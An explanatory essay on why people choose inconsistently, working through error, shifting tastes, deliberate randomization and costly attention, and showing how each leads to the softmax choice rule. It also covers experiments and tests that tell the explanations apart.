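# Why People Choose Inconsistently: Error, Changing Preferences or Deliberate Randomization

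## Inconsistent choices and the explanations offered for them

Economists and psychologists use the term stochastic choice when a person who is offered the same options again chooses differently. For example, someone might answer the same question ten times, with other questions in between, and pick option A seven times and option B three times. The term also covers the probabilities that describe such behaviour, here 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B. Ten answers give only a rough estimate of these probabilities, because a person who picks A half the time in the long run would still pick it seven or more times in about 17 percent of sets of ten answers. From here on, 70/30 means that a person picks A 70 percent of the time and B 30 percent of the time over a long run of repeated questions.

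One explanation is error. She always prefers A but sometimes misreads a number or loses concentration, and on three occasions the slip was big enough to make B seem better. Her seven choices of A then show her preference, and her three choices of B are mistakes. Agranov and Ortoleva (2022), in *Revealed Preferences for Randomization*, an overview of experiments on the subject, describe this as the approach that ordinary empirical work in economics implicitly takes.

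Another explanation is that the person's preference changes. Someone who chooses A seven times and B three times may have wanted A on seven occasions and B on the other three, so that none of her choices was a mistake. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011) illustrate this in *Transitivity of Preferences* with a student who repeatedly offers his adviser a choice between two places to meet. Out of thirty offers of each pair, she chooses the alumni center over the library twenty times, the library over the coffee shop twenty times, and the coffee shop over the alumni center twenty times, so her preferences seem circular. But she always picks the place nearest to where she is teaching, and she teaches in a different building on Mondays, Wednesdays and Fridays. Her ranking is consistent on any given day, and the choices she makes less often are not mistakes.

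Or she mixes her answers on purpose, because she would rather have a 70 percent chance of A and a 30 percent chance of B than either one for certain. The economist Mark Machina suggested this in 1985, but experimenters began studying it in earnest only in the 2010s. If deliberate randomization is the right explanation, asking which option she "really" prefers misses the point, because she chose the mix itself.

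A person may also be unable to rank A and B at all, a condition economists call incomplete preferences. This is easy to confuse with indifference, but the two differ in how people respond when one option improves slightly. An indifferent person takes whichever option improves by a cent. A person who cannot say whether she would rather be a teacher or a nurse will probably still be stuck after hearing that the nursing job pays ten dollars more a year. Agranov and Ortoleva point out that someone may want to randomize between two options because she cannot compare them, so incomplete preferences may be a reason for deliberate randomization as well as an alternative to it.

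She may also be exploring, choosing B now and then to find out how it turns out so that she can choose better later. Those choices are neither errors nor signs of a new taste, and they should become rarer as she learns. She has much more to find out about restaurants than about options whose every payoff and probability an experimenter has stated, though even then she might still be discovering how she feels about risk.

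Different explanations may apply to different people, and more than one may apply to the same person. Agranov and Ortoleva, who have done much of the work on deliberate randomization, accept that preferences vary and that people make mistakes, and see the wish to randomize as an additional cause.

### Lotteries, expected utility and paying one question

Experimenters mostly study inconsistent choices with lotteries, which pay stated amounts with stated probabilities. One lottery might offer a 9/24 chance of $4.50 and otherwise nothing. Its expected value, the average payoff over many plays, is 9/24 × $4.50, or about $1.69. People often turn down the lottery with the higher expected value. Expected utility theory, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern derived from axioms in 1944, allows for this. In the theory, each sum of money has a utility, u, and a person chooses the lottery with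 the highest average utility.

Ivan Moscati, a historian of economics, gives an example in *Measuring the Economizing Mind in the 1940s and 1950s*. Suppose a person is indifferent between $600 for sure and a lottery with a 40 percent chance of $500 and a 60 percent chance of $1,000. In this theory, the two options then have equal utility. The zero and the unit of the utility scale are arbitrary, as they are for temperature, so we can set u($500) = 0 and u($1,000) = 1. Then u($600) = 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. The lottery has an expected value of $800, so she is risk averse and would give up $200 on average to avoid the risk. Her utility curve flattens as the amount rises, with the first $100 above $500 adding 0.6 to her utility and the next $400 adding only 0.4.

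The axioms also hold preferences fixed. Someone who prefers A to B does not reverse when the question comes round again, so a 70/30 record needs some addition to the theory, such as random error or a utility curve that shifts from day to day. Deliberate randomization needs more than an addition. Call a chance device that delivers A with probability p and B with probability 1 − p a mixture. Its expected utility is

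p × u(A) + (1 − p) × u(B),

which is a weighted average of two numbers and can never exceed the larger of them. A person who follows the theory may be content with a mixture when A and B are equally good, but she never strictly prefers one. If she does, then either she weighs probabilities in some way that the theory forbids, or her ranking has gaps.

Inconsistent choices can also depend on how the experimenter pays. If all ten answers are paid, choosing A seven times and B three times can be a sensible way to spread risk, much as an investor holds more than one share. To remove this reason to diversify, experimenters commonly announce that they will draw one question at random at the end and pay only that one. Someone who follows expected utility should then treat each question as though it were the only one. People with a taste for mixing can still randomize under this rule, because choosing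 A seven times and B three times gives them A with probability 0.7. The same payment rule is therefore used both in experiments that treat inconsistency as noise and in experiments that look for deliberate randomization.

### The early record

Psychologists noticed stochastic choice before economists had a theory that it contradicted. In 1927 Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, began from the fact that an observer who compares the same two weights, shades of gray or samples of handwriting on successive occasions gives different judgments. He concluded that the inner response to a stimulus "fluctuates" around a most common value, and he used the fluctuation to build a scale on which two specimens lie farther apart the more lopsided the judgments about them are. In his simplest case, where the responses to every specimen scatter equally widely, the distance is 1.414 times the number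 of standard deviations that corresponds to the observed proportion under a bell curve. If an observer ranks A above B 70% of the time, that number is 0.524, which puts A about 0.74 standard deviations above B.

Thurstone warned in *Three Psychophysical Laws* that the proportions in his law show only how often the observer judged the same way, not how often the judgment was correct, because the law does not refer to any outside measure of the thing judged. The warning also applies to preferences, which makes the error explanation hard to check. To call the three choices of B mistakes, one must already know that she prefers A, and the usual evidence for that is that she chose A more often.

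Mosteller and Nogee (1951), in *An Experimental Measurement of Utility*, applied the idea to choices about money. Early in 1949 they began offering small bets at poker dice to ten undergraduates and five members of the Massachusetts National Guard, repeating the bets over about four months. A participant could refuse a bet, or accept it and either lose 5 cents or win a stated sum. Following Thurstone, Mosteller and Nogee treated a participant who accepted a bet half the time as indifferent between accepting and refusing it, which allowed them to compute utilities. Suppose the utility of no change is 0 and that of losing 5 cents is −1. If a participant accepts half the time when the chance of winning is one in three, the prize must have a utility of 2, since 1/3 × 2 − 2/3 × 1 = 0. They were able to draw a utility curve for everyone except one undergraduate, whose choices were too erratic.

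The method assumes that a person picks the option with the larger expected utility more than half the time, and that an indifferent person picks each option half the time. *Measuring Utility by a Single-Response Sequential Method* (Becker, DeGroot and Marschak, 1964) calls this the Fechner postulate, after the nineteenth-century psychophysicist. *Some Experiments and Related Theory on the Measurement of Utility* (Davidson, Siegel and Suppes, 1955) pointed out a flaw in the method. In almost every question, participants chose between a gamble and not playing, so any pleasure or distaste they took in gambling itself affected the measured utility of money.

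*Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory* (Davidson and Marschak, 1958) lists five ways to handle inconsistent choices. The first is to keep the theory as a standard of good choice and call every departure from it an error. The second is to deny that the options were the same, since a dollar now and a dollar in ten minutes are different things. The third is to treat every reversal as a sign of indifference, which Davidson and Marschak doubted because it would probably make indifference turn up everywhere. The fourth is to define preference by frequency, as Mosteller and Nogee had done. The fifth, which Davidson and Marschak adopted, is to write choice probabilities into the axioms.

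In *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), the psychologist Amos Tversky had eight Harvard undergraduates choose between five gambles, offered in all ten possible pairs. Each pair came up twenty times over five weekly sessions, with other gambles in between, and one trial per session counted for payment. Offered a 7/24 chance of $5.00 or a 9/24 chance of $4.50, one participant took the first gamble 14 times out of 20, although its expected value was lower ($1.46 against $1.69). Two other participants split the same pair the same way. He also chose both ways in the other nine pairs. If choosing both ways means indifference, all five gambles were equally good to him. But offered an 11/24 chance of $4.00 or the 7/24 chance of $5.00, he took the $4.00 gamble 17 times out of 20, which does not look like indifference.

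Tversky attributed the inconsistency to "inherent variability or momentary fluctuation" in how people evaluate options, which could mean either errors or passing changes in taste. He did not mention deliberate randomization. His eight participants were unsure afterwards whether any pair had been repeated, so they probably did not plan to split their answers 70/30, though they may have wanted to randomize each time they chose. They are also a poor sample of people in general, because Tversky selected them from eighteen volunteers after a trial session suggested that their preferences were circular. Still, Agranov and Ortoleva report that in later experiments almost everyone reverses at least one choice and most people do so often.

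### The softmax rule

The formula that most researchers now use for such frequencies goes back to R. Duncan Luce, a mathematical psychologist, and his 1959 book *Individual Choice Behavior*. Luce assumed that the odds of choosing A over B do not depend on what else is on offer. One consequence is the ratio rule, which Decision Science News sets out in a piece on his career: if every option has a positive strength, the probability of choosing one of them is its strength divided by the sum of all the strengths. Write the strength of an option as exp(β × its utility) and the result is the softmax rule, also called logit. For two options with utilities uA and uB,

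P(A) = exp(β uA) / [exp(β uA) + exp(β uB)].

The parameter β sets how closely choices follow utility. At β = 0 the person picks at random, and when β is large she takes the better option almost every time. AI researchers call the assumption that people choose this way Boltzmann rationality, because the formula has the same form as the Boltzmann distribution in physics.

Dividing P(A) by P(B) leaves exp(β(uA − uB)), so the person who splits 70/30 has

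β(uA − uB) = ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85.

Her choices determine only the product of β and the utility gap. If β = 1, the gap is 0.85, and if β = 10, it is 0.085. On this one question, someone who cares a good deal about the difference but chooses sloppily looks the same as someone who barely cares but chooses precisely. The size of the gap is the strength of her preference, and separating it from β requires other questions and a fixed unit of utility.

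Choice frequencies also stop being informative about the size of a utility gap once they reach 0 or 100 percent. Davidson and Marschak noted that a person always takes six cents over five, and thousands of dollars over nothing. If choice probabilities measured utility gaps directly, these two gaps would be the same size, which is absurd. Softmax cannot fit such choices exactly, because no finite gap gives a probability of exactly 1.

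The 0.85 depends only on the choice frequencies, and theorists can derive the softmax rule from error, changing preferences or a taste for mixing. The explanation matters to each group that uses the rule, for different reasons. Economists who study demand use it to estimate how much buyers value price and quality, and a purchase made by mistake is poor evidence that the buyer gained from it. Psychologists fit it to judgments and classifications as well as preferences, and they want to explain the process behind the variation. AI preference learners, systems that infer what people value from their choices or comparisons, use it to turn answers into estimated utilities. If such a system acts for the person who splits 70/30, the explanation affects whether it should always give her A, ask her what she wants today, or give her A seven times in ten.

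## How the softmax rule follows from each explanation

Luce derived the softmax rule from an assumption about odds. Other theorists later derived it from momentary changes in taste, mistakes, a preference for randomizing and the effort of paying attention. The derivations are short enough to work through for the person who picks A over B 70 percent of the time. With β = 1 and B's utility set to 0 for simplicity, the softmax rule implies that A has a utility of about 0.847.

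### A random term for each option

In the additive noise model, each time she faces the choice she gives each option a score equal to its utility plus a random term, and takes the option with the higher score. In Thurstone's version, the random terms follow a bell curve. The softmax rule follows if the terms are independent and have a Gumbel distribution, which looks like a bell curve with a longer tail on the right. The probability that a Gumbel term falls below x is exp(−exp(−βx)). Its standard deviation is about 1.28/β, so a large β means little noise.

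The easiest proof turns scores into waiting times. For each option, let T = exp(−β × score). A higher score gives a shorter T, so she takes the option with the shorter T. For an option with utility u, the Gumbel formula makes T longer than t with probability exp(−t × exp(βu)). This is the distribution of waiting times for events that happen at a constant average rate, such as the clicks of a Geiger counter, and here the rate is exp(βu). If a counter for A averages 2.33 clicks a minute and a counter for B averages one, the first click comes from A with probability 2.33/3.33, or 0.70. For any two utilities, the probability that A clicks first is its rate, exp(βuA), divided by the sum of both rates, which is the softmax rule. The same argument works for ten options.

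The mathematical psychologists Holman and Marley found this result. The economist Daniel McFadden (1972), in *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior*, proved the converse, that if the terms are independent and share one distribution, only the Gumbel distribution gives the softmax rule for menus of every size. Matějka and McKay, in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, found no clear economic or psychological justification for assuming that people's tastes or mistakes follow this distribution.

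The proof is the same whether the random term is a real but passing taste or a misjudgment, because the term matters only when she compares the scores. A and B might be two restaurants. If the term is a taste, B's score is higher on a day when she craves what B cooks, and she is right to go there because she would enjoy it more. If the term is a misjudgment, she might misremember B's menu, go there, and get a utility of 0 when she could have had 0.85. If someone always booked A for her, she would lose something in the first case but not in the second.

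A random preference model can also produce a 70/30 split. If she draws a new degree of risk aversion for each choice, 70 percent of the draws must make her prefer A. But the softmax formula follows only for particular distributions of the draws.

Choice probabilities can also describe a population in which nobody's choices vary. McFadden (1976) pointed out in his survey *Quantal Choice Analysis* that one person who draws new tastes each time is formally equivalent to a crowd of people with fixed but different tastes, from which an experimenter picks someone at random. He thought this would appeal to economists, since everyone in the crowd can be perfectly consistent. In that case 70/30 means that 70 people in 100 prefer A.

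### A liking for mixtures or a cost of precision

Now drop the random term and let her choose the probability p of taking A. She picks p to maximize

p × uA + (1 − p) × uB + (1/β) × H(p),

where H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p) is the entropy of the mixture, a measure of how unpredictable it is. Entropy is 0 when p is 0 or 1 and reaches its maximum, 0.693, at an even split. Raising p slightly adds uA − uB to her average utility per unit of p and changes the entropy by ln((1 − p)/p) per unit. At the best p the two effects cancel, so

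β(uA − uB) = ln(p/(1 − p)),

and solving for p gives the softmax rule again. With uA = 0.847, uB = 0 and β = 1, the sums are as follows.

| Probability of A | Average utility | Entropy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.424 | 0.693 | 1.117 |
| 0.7 | 0.593 | 0.611 | 1.204 |
| 0.9 | 0.763 | 0.325 | 1.088 |
| 1.0 | 0.847 | 0 | 0.847 |

Economists call this a perturbed utility model, because it adds a curved term to expected utility. *Stochastic Choice and Revealed Perturbed Utility* (Fudenberg, Iijima and Strzalecki, 2015) discusses several interpretations of the curved term. In the one that goes back to Machina, she likes mixing. If she cared only about average utility, she would choose p = 1, as expected utility theory requires. The entropy term is the extra value she gets from mixing.

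They also give a reason why she might like mixing. Suppose she is unsure how good the options are for her and worries that the one she neglects will turn out better than she thought. In the softmax case, she acts as though an option she picks with probability p carried a hidden bonus of −(1/β) ln p. At 70/30 the bonus is 0.36 for A and 1.20 for B, which brings the total for each option to 1.20, so she has no reason to change the mixture. If she chose A more often, the bonus on B would grow and she would shift back toward B. She is similar to a person who cannot rank A and B at all.

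The entropy term can equally well stand for effort. Subtracting a constant from the total does not change the best p, so adding a bonus of H(p) leads to the same choice as subtracting an effort of 0.693 − H(p). That effort is zero for a coin toss and 0.693 for certainty. She would like to get A every time, but being careful is tiring. Going from a coin toss to certainty would raise her average utility by 0.424 but take 0.693 in effort, so it is not worthwhile. Going only to 70/30 raises her average utility by 0.169 and takes 0.082 in effort. Her choices of B are then slips that were not worth the effort of preventing.

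Fudenberg and colleagues note that a person with the entropy term is observationally equivalent to one with independent Gumbel terms. Choice data cannot distinguish the two, however many choices and menus the data cover.

### Paying for information

Matějka and McKay model someone who must choose between two options without initially knowing their payoffs. She knows how such options usually turn out, and she can study these two before choosing. Studying lowers her payoff by λ per unit of information, where information is the average reduction in the entropy of her beliefs. This is roughly a fixed deduction for each yes-or-no question she asks, and she can ask any questions she likes.

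It never pays her to learn more than she needs for picking an option, so the cost depends only on how closely her choices follow the true payoffs. Let q be the probability that she takes A, averaged over all the situations that she might be in. In a situation where A pays vA and B pays vB, she takes A with probability p, and her information costs

λ × [p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))],

averaged over situations. If she always takes A with probability q, whatever the facts, the cost is zero. Setting the gain from a slightly higher p equal to the extra cost gives

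p/(1 − p) = [q/(1 − q)] × exp((vA − vB)/λ).

Changing p in one situation also changes q a little, but q is already the value that makes the total cost smallest, so a small shift in it has no effect. In the form that Matějka and McKay use, the result is

P(A) = q exp(vA/λ) / [q exp(vA/λ) + (1 − q) exp(vB/λ)].

If the two options look alike before she studies them, q is one half and drops out, leaving the softmax rule with β = 1/λ. With λ = 1 and a payoff gap of 0.85, she chooses A 70 percent of the time. Choosing B is a mistake, but a sensible one given the effort of learning about the options. The model can explain different answers to the same question only if she studies the options afresh each time, because if she remembered her conclusion she would repeat it.

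Choice frequencies can mislead badly when the options do not look alike beforehand. Let λ = 1, and suppose that A is better by 1.10 in about 45 percent of situations and B is better by 0.54 in the rest. Her best strategy is to take A in 80 percent of all situations, which means 92 percent of those where A is better and 70 percent of those where B is better. An observer who saw only the situations where B is better and fitted the plain softmax rule would conclude that A was better by 0.85.

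### Luce's axiom

Luce assumes that the odds of choosing A over B don't depend on which other options are available. When A and B are the only options, this assumption allows any split between them. For example, strengths of 7 and 3 produce a 70/30 split.

The axiom restricts choices only once there is a third option, and the economist Gerard Debreu objected to that restriction in 1960. Suppose A is a train and B is a red bus, and the city adds a blue bus that she regards as no different from the red one. By Luce's rule the strengths are 7, 3 and 3, so the train's share falls from 70 percent to 7/13, or 54 percent. Surely she would still take the train 70 percent of the time and split the rest between the buses. Independent Gumbel terms lead to the same odd result because they make her liking for the red bus unrelated to her liking for the blue one. McFadden favored normal terms, which can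 be correlated, but in 1976 he considered them impractical to compute for more than four options. Matějka and McKay's model avoids the problem because someone who knows that the two buses are the same treats them as one option.

Luce's axiom also leaves open how strength depends on utility. If strengths were equal to dollar values, options worth $7 and $3 would be chosen 70/30, and so would options worth $14 and $6. A softmax rule that gave 70/30 for the first pair would give 84/16 for the second, because doubling the amounts doubles the gap between them. Breitmoser (2021), in *An axiomatic foundation of conditional logit*, showed that McFadden's version of the formula, which ties strength to the measured attributes of the options, needs four assumptions, including Luce's.

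We can't infer the mechanism from any of this, because the axiom holds for anyone who follows the softmax rule, whether their tastes change from moment to moment, they make careless mistakes or they like to randomize.

### When the noise is not Gumbel

If the random terms follow a bell curve, the choice probabilities follow the probit model, which is Thurstone's simplest case. With only one pair of options, probit is hard to distinguish from softmax. If both are fitted to a 70/30 split and the utility gap is then doubled, the probability of choosing A is 84.5 percent under softmax and 85.3 percent under probit. Detecting this difference would take thousands of repetitions.

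Noise and deliberate randomization can also produce the same choice probabilities when the noise is not Gumbel. Suppose that P(A) = G(uA − uB), where G is a smooth rising curve set by the noise distribution. A person with no noise could instead pick the probability p of choosing A to maximize p × (uA − uB) − K(p), where the penalty K has slope G⁻¹(p). At her best p, the gap uA − uB equals G⁻¹(p), so p = G(uA − uB), as it does with noise. For softmax, K is the entropy penalty, and for the bell curve it is slightly different. The result extends to larger menus. *Nontransitive Preferences and Stochastic Rationalizability* (Fosgerau and Rehbeck, 2023) cites proofs that any additive noise model can take this form, so the perturbed utility model covers both random shocks and a preference for randomizing.

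The match is less perfect when the same simple cost has to work for several menus. Fudenberg and colleagues give an example with bell-curve noise. One menu has two good options and a poor one, and the other has one good option and six poor ones. Each good option is chosen slightly more often in the large menu (45.7 against 45.3 percent), and each poor option slightly less often (9.0 against 9.5 percent). No cost that depends only on each option's own probability can produce this, because under such a cost both probabilities would have to move in the same direction. Luce's axiom fares worse, because with menus of three or more options it fails for independent noise of any shape other than the Gumbel.

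The choice rule depends on the penalty. If she loses η times the sum of the squared probabilities, the best p is 1/2 + (uA − uB)/(4η) when that is below 1, and otherwise she always takes A. This rule can therefore fit someone who always takes six cents over five.

The costly attention model gives the softmax rule when information is measured by entropy. Fosgerau, Melo and colleagues (2020) showed in *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention* that with other measures, and for a given set of prior beliefs, the model can reproduce any additive noise model. A person's mistakes from inattention can therefore look like temporary changes in taste, whatever their distribution.

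### What a single pair reveals

Choices from one pair fix only the product of β and the utility gap, and each derivation gives that limit a different meaning.

| Explanation | What 1/β measures | What happens when she takes B |
|---|---|---|
| Passing tastes | How much her tastes vary | She wants B that day |
| Misjudgment | The typical size of her errors | She gets the worse option by mistake |
| Liking for mixtures | How much she values mixing | She carries out the mixture she wanted |
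| Cost of precision | How tiring it is to be careful | She lets a slip happen |
| Costly attention | The price of information | What she learned pointed to B |

In every row, multiplying all utilities and 1/β by ten leaves her choices unchanged. Fudenberg and colleagues prove a general version for perturbed utility, showing that even unlimited data from a rich set of menus determine utility and cost only up to a common multiple, apart from constants that do not affect choice. Asking more questions helps establish the relative sizes of the utility gaps, but not whether the gaps are large or small. For example, if she picks A over B 70 percent of the time and A over C 84 percent of the time, the softmax rule implies that C is about twice as far below A in utility as B is.

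Suppose we measure utility in expected dollars, and A is worth $1 more than B on average. Her β is then 0.85 per dollar. Someone else who splits the same pair 52/48 has a β of 0.08 per dollar. He may be much less careful than she is, or he may care much less about a dollar. We rule out the second explanation when we give them both the same utility for a dollar. Matějka and McKay similarly point out that multiplying every payoff by some factor has the same effect as dividing the unit cost of information by that factor.

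The name Boltzmann rationality suggests that β measures how rational a person is. That makes sense for the rows of the table in which she would rather have had A. It does not make sense for passing tastes, where she gets what she wants every time, or for a liking for mixtures, where a higher β would only mean that she likes mixing less. A preference learner that fits the formula to her answers gets the same β and the same utilities in all these cases. If it then treats the choices of B as errors, that is an assumption its designers made.

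Pooling many people's answers adds another ambiguity. In *Irrational Random Utility Models*, Caliari and Petri (2024) imagine diners who all rank frogs' legs last, with half preferring chicken to steak and half preferring steak to chicken. Half order chicken and half order steak, whether or not frogs' legs are on the menu. The totals would be the same if every diner instead switched when frogs' legs appeared, half from chicken to steak and half from steak to chicken, although none of these diners follows a ranking. All the diners can be switchers only if the split is even. With a 51/49 split, at least 2 percent must have a stable ranking. But Caliari and Petri show that a population whose choices fit the softmax rule could always include some people who don't follow a ranking.

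Choices from one pair of options therefore cannot show why a person is inconsistent. If learning about the options takes effort, the one she chooses more often may not even be the better one. Choices from larger menus can distinguish some of the explanations. For others, researchers need different evidence, such as whether she accepts an offer to have a coin tossed for her. Fosgerau and Rehbeck suggest decision times and brain imaging for models that choices alone cannot distinguish.

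## Predictions that tell the theories apart

Additive noise, random preferences and deliberate mixing can all account for a person picking A over B 70 percent of the time. They often predict different choices when the menu changes, so an experimenter can vary the menu to help tell them apart.

### A lottery that is worse for everyone

Suppose she can have a 50 percent chance of $10 or a 50 percent chance of $9. The second lottery is dominated, meaning that anyone who prefers more money to less would rather have the first. Its expected value is $0.50 lower. Under the softmax rule with β = 0.85 per dollar, the value that gave a 70/30 split for a gap of $1, she would choose the dominated lottery 40 percent of the time. This is hard to believe, and Agranov and Ortoleva (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, found that people almost never vary their answers when one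 lottery is clearly better.

A person who draws a new preference on each occasion never chooses a dominated lottery, such as one that pays $9 where an otherwise identical lottery pays $10, because every preference she might draw ranks $10 above $9. She also avoids it if she randomizes deliberately and cares only about her chances of ending up with each sum, because replacing it with the better lottery improves any mixture that includes it. But if her utility includes the entropy term from the perturbed utility model, she puts some probability on every option, however bad, because entropy rises so steeply near p = 0. She therefore chooses dominated lotteries as often as the softmax rule implies.

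A single dominated choice does not refute random preferences, since anyone can misread a number. The 40 percent figure also holds only if the noise is as large for this pair as for any other.

### Majorities that go in a circle

Suppose a person's ranking each day is equally likely to be ABC, BCA or CAB. She prefers A to B under the first and third rankings, B to C under the first and second, and C to A under the second and third. Over many days, she therefore picks A over B, B over C and C over A two thirds of the time each. The student who meets her adviser in the building nearest to her classroom shows the same pattern.

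Simple additive noise cannot produce a cycle in which a person picks A over B, B over C, and C over A, each more than half the time. If the random terms added to the options' utilities all have the same distribution, she picks A over B more than half the time only if A has the higher utility. The cycle would require A to have more utility than B, B more than C, and C more than A, which is impossible.

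Random preferences can produce majority choices that form a circle, but only within limits. No ranking can put A over B, B over C and C over A, so each ranking agrees with at most two of these choices, and their probabilities can add up to at most 2. Two thirds each reaches that limit, and 70 percent each would rule out random preferences. A circle also requires rankings that differ in more than one respect. If only a person's risk aversion varies, and more of it always favors the safer of two lotteries, her majority choices match those of her median level of risk aversion and cannot form a circle.

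A stricter condition is strong stochastic transitivity. If a person picks A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, she must pick A over C at least as often as she makes the more frequent of those two choices. The softmax rule satisfies this. If she picks A over B 70% of the time and B over C 70% of the time, it predicts that she picks A over C 84% of the time. But suppose she picks a trip to Paris over a trip to Rome half the time, and always picks Paris plus a dollar over Paris alone. The condition then requires her to pick Paris plus a dollar over Rome every time, even though one dollar would surely not settle the choice between the two cities.

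Simple noise models ignore how similar two options are, which is also why they fail on the red and blue buses. *Moderate Utility* (He and Natenzon, 2023) divides the utility gap by a measure of how different the options are. A one-dollar discount then settles the choice between two otherwise identical trips to Paris but barely affects the choice between Paris and Rome. This adjustment can also explain why people rarely choose a 50 percent chance of $9 over a 50 percent chance of $10.

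### Random expected utility

For lotteries, the standard random preference model is random expected utility, which Gul and Pesendorfer (2006), in *Random Expected Utility*, put on an axiomatic footing. On each occasion she draws a utility function and takes the lottery with the highest expected utility under it. They showed that choice probabilities fit this model exactly when they meet four conditions. One is continuity. The others are easier to test:

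- Adding a lottery to the menu never raises the probability of choosing another.
- She never picks a lottery that is a mixture of others on the menu.
- If every lottery on the menu is mixed with the same extra lottery in the same proportion, her choice probabilities stay the same.

The condition on mixtures holds because, under any utility function she draws, a mixture is never worth more than its best component. She could pick the mixture only in a tie, and ties have probability zero by assumption.

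Under additive noise, a person choosing between A and B would sometimes pick a half-and-half mixture of the two if it were added to the menu with its own Gumbel term. With the utilities used earlier, 0.847 for A and 0 for B, the softmax rule gives 48 percent for A, 31 percent for the mixture and 21 percent for B. The mixture's average utility is lower than A's, but its random term is sometimes large enough to make it the top option.

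### Wanting the mixture

Machina (1985), in *Stochastic choice functions generated from deterministic preferences over lotteries*, proposed that a person with fixed preferences can still make varied choices. A device that picks lottery A with probability 0.7 and lottery B otherwise is also a lottery over sums of money. Someone who can randomize therefore chooses among all the mixtures of A and B, even if the experimenter offers only those two. If her preferences are convex, she likes a mixture of two equally good lotteries at least as much as either one. When she likes it strictly more, she randomizes on purpose and violates expected utility theory.

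*Deliberately Stochastic* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and colleagues, 2018) describes one reason she might have such preferences. In its cautious stochastic choice model, she has several utility functions and behaves as though she were unsure which to use. For each function, she works out a lottery's certainty equivalent, the sure sum that would be just as good. She values the lottery at the lowest of these sums and chooses the mixture with the highest value.

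Suppose lottery A pays $20 with probability 0.85 and otherwise nothing, while lottery B pays $10 with probability 0.9 and $120 with probability 0.1. A person choosing between them has two utility functions. Under the first, she has limited use for more than $20, so each dollar up to $20 adds 1 to her utility and each further dollar adds 0.3. Under the second, she dreads leaving with almost nothing, so each of the first ten dollars adds 3 and each further dollar adds 1.

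The first function gives A a utility of 0.85 × 20 = 17, the same as $17 for sure, and B a utility of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 50 = 14, the same as $14 for sure. The second gives A a utility of 0.85 × 40 = 34, the same as $14 for sure, and B a utility of 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 140 = 41, the same as $21 for sure.

| Option | Certainty equivalent, first utility | Certainty equivalent, second utility | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
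| A | $17.00 | $14.00 | $14.00 |
| B | $14.00 | $21.00 | $14.00 |
| Half A, half B | $15.50 | $17.50 | $15.50 |
| 70% A, 30% B | $16.10 | $16.10 | $16.10 |

She values each lottery at $14 and a coin toss between them at $15.50. She values a mixture of 70% A and 30% B most. Below 70% A, her first utility gives the lower value, which rises as A's share increases. Above 70%, her second utility gives the lower value, which falls as A's share increases. Because she prefers to mix, her answers vary even though she makes no errors and her tastes don't change.

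A man with the same two utility functions could instead follow random expected utility and draw the first one 70 percent of the time. He prefers A under the first and B under the second, so he also chooses A 70 percent of the time and B 30 percent. Unlike her, he uses one function at a time instead of considering both at once.

*Motivating Mixtures* (Adeney, 2026) proposes a test for people who choose A over B 70 percent of the time, which is to offer them a choice between A and a 70/30 mixture of A and B. Someone who randomizes deliberately takes the mixture every time, because they already picked it as the best of all the mixtures. Someone whose preferences change takes A 70 percent of the time, because whenever they prefer A to B, they also prefer A to the mixture. Someone who makes errors according to the softmax rule takes A 56 percent of the time, because the mixture lies only 0.3 of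 the way from A to B and the utility gap shrinks to 0.25. This last prediction requires the mixture's utility to lie between those of A and B, as it does under expected utility. Someone who cannot rank A and B probably cannot rank A and the mixture either, so Adeney also lets people skip a question and receive an undisclosed lottery.

A second test uses a sure sum. She always takes $15 over A, which she values at $14. When each option is replaced with a coin toss between that option and B, she switches to the toss that includes A, because it is worth $15.50 to her and the toss between $15 and B only $14.50. He picks A over $15 in 70 percent of cases and picks the toss with A equally often, as the third condition on Gul and Pesendorfer's list requires.

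Her switch shows certainty bias, an extra liking for sure things that the economist Maurice Allais made famous with similar examples. Caution lowers the value of a lottery whose certainty equivalents differ across utility functions, but a sure $15 is worth $15 under all of them. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues prove that, with finitely many utility functions, a person in their model strictly wants to randomize somewhere if and only if she shows certainty bias somewhere. The model therefore predicts that the same people will vary their answers and make Allais's choices. Agranov and Ortoleva found this correlation.

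### Adding an option

The first condition on the list is regularity. Every random preference model, including additive noise, satisfies it, because an option that is best on a long menu is also best on any shorter menu that still includes it.

The cautious person breaks the rule that adding an option never makes another option more likely to be chosen. From a menu of A and a sure $15, she always takes the $15, because A alone is worth less to her. When B is added, she takes A 70 percent of the time and B the rest, because that mixture covers both of her worries and is worth $16.10 to her. By contrast, the man who draws one utility function at a time takes A 70 percent of the time from either menu.

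Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues prove that if someone who randomizes in the way Machina describes has continuous preferences and ever strictly prefers to randomize, she violates regularity on some menu. They add that this doesn't make her irrational, since she has a stable ranking of lotteries and always gets the best one she can.

*Normative Ceilings and Stochastic Giving* (2023) objects that predicting violations of regularity is wrong for the three in five participants in one experiment who satisfy it. This objection is weaker than it looks, because the theorem requires a violation on at least one menu and an experiment includes only a few. Still, people can want to randomize without ever violating regularity. In the perturbed utility model of Fudenberg and colleagues, which rewards variety in the choice probabilities themselves, regularity always holds.

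Regularity is the condition that adding an option never makes an existing one more likely to be chosen. Violating it doesn't show that someone is hedging. Shoppers may buy a product more often after the shop adds a plainly worse version of it, but a person who hedges would ignore the worse version because it cannot improve any mixture of options. Matějka and McKay's rational inattention model can also violate regularity, because a new option can change what is worth learning.

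Hedging can also make majority choices form a cycle. If the chance of $20 in A falls from 85 to 84 percent, she values A at $13.60 and still values B at $14, so a sure $13.80 falls between them. She always takes B over the $13.80 and the $13.80 over A, but she picks A over B 69 percent of the time. The three probabilities add up to 2.69, which is more than random preferences allow. Her ranking of single lotteries is consistent, and the cycle appears only because she picks A 69 percent of the time to get the mixture she wants, even though she likes B better.

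### The order of the answers

Suppose a person answers the same question ten times in each of many sessions and picks A 70 percent of the time overall. If each answer is an independent draw, she picks A exactly seven times in about 27 percent of sessions. If her answers follow a mood that lasts all session, she picks A ten times in 70 percent of sessions and never in the rest. If she deliberately balances her answers within each session, she picks A seven times in each one.

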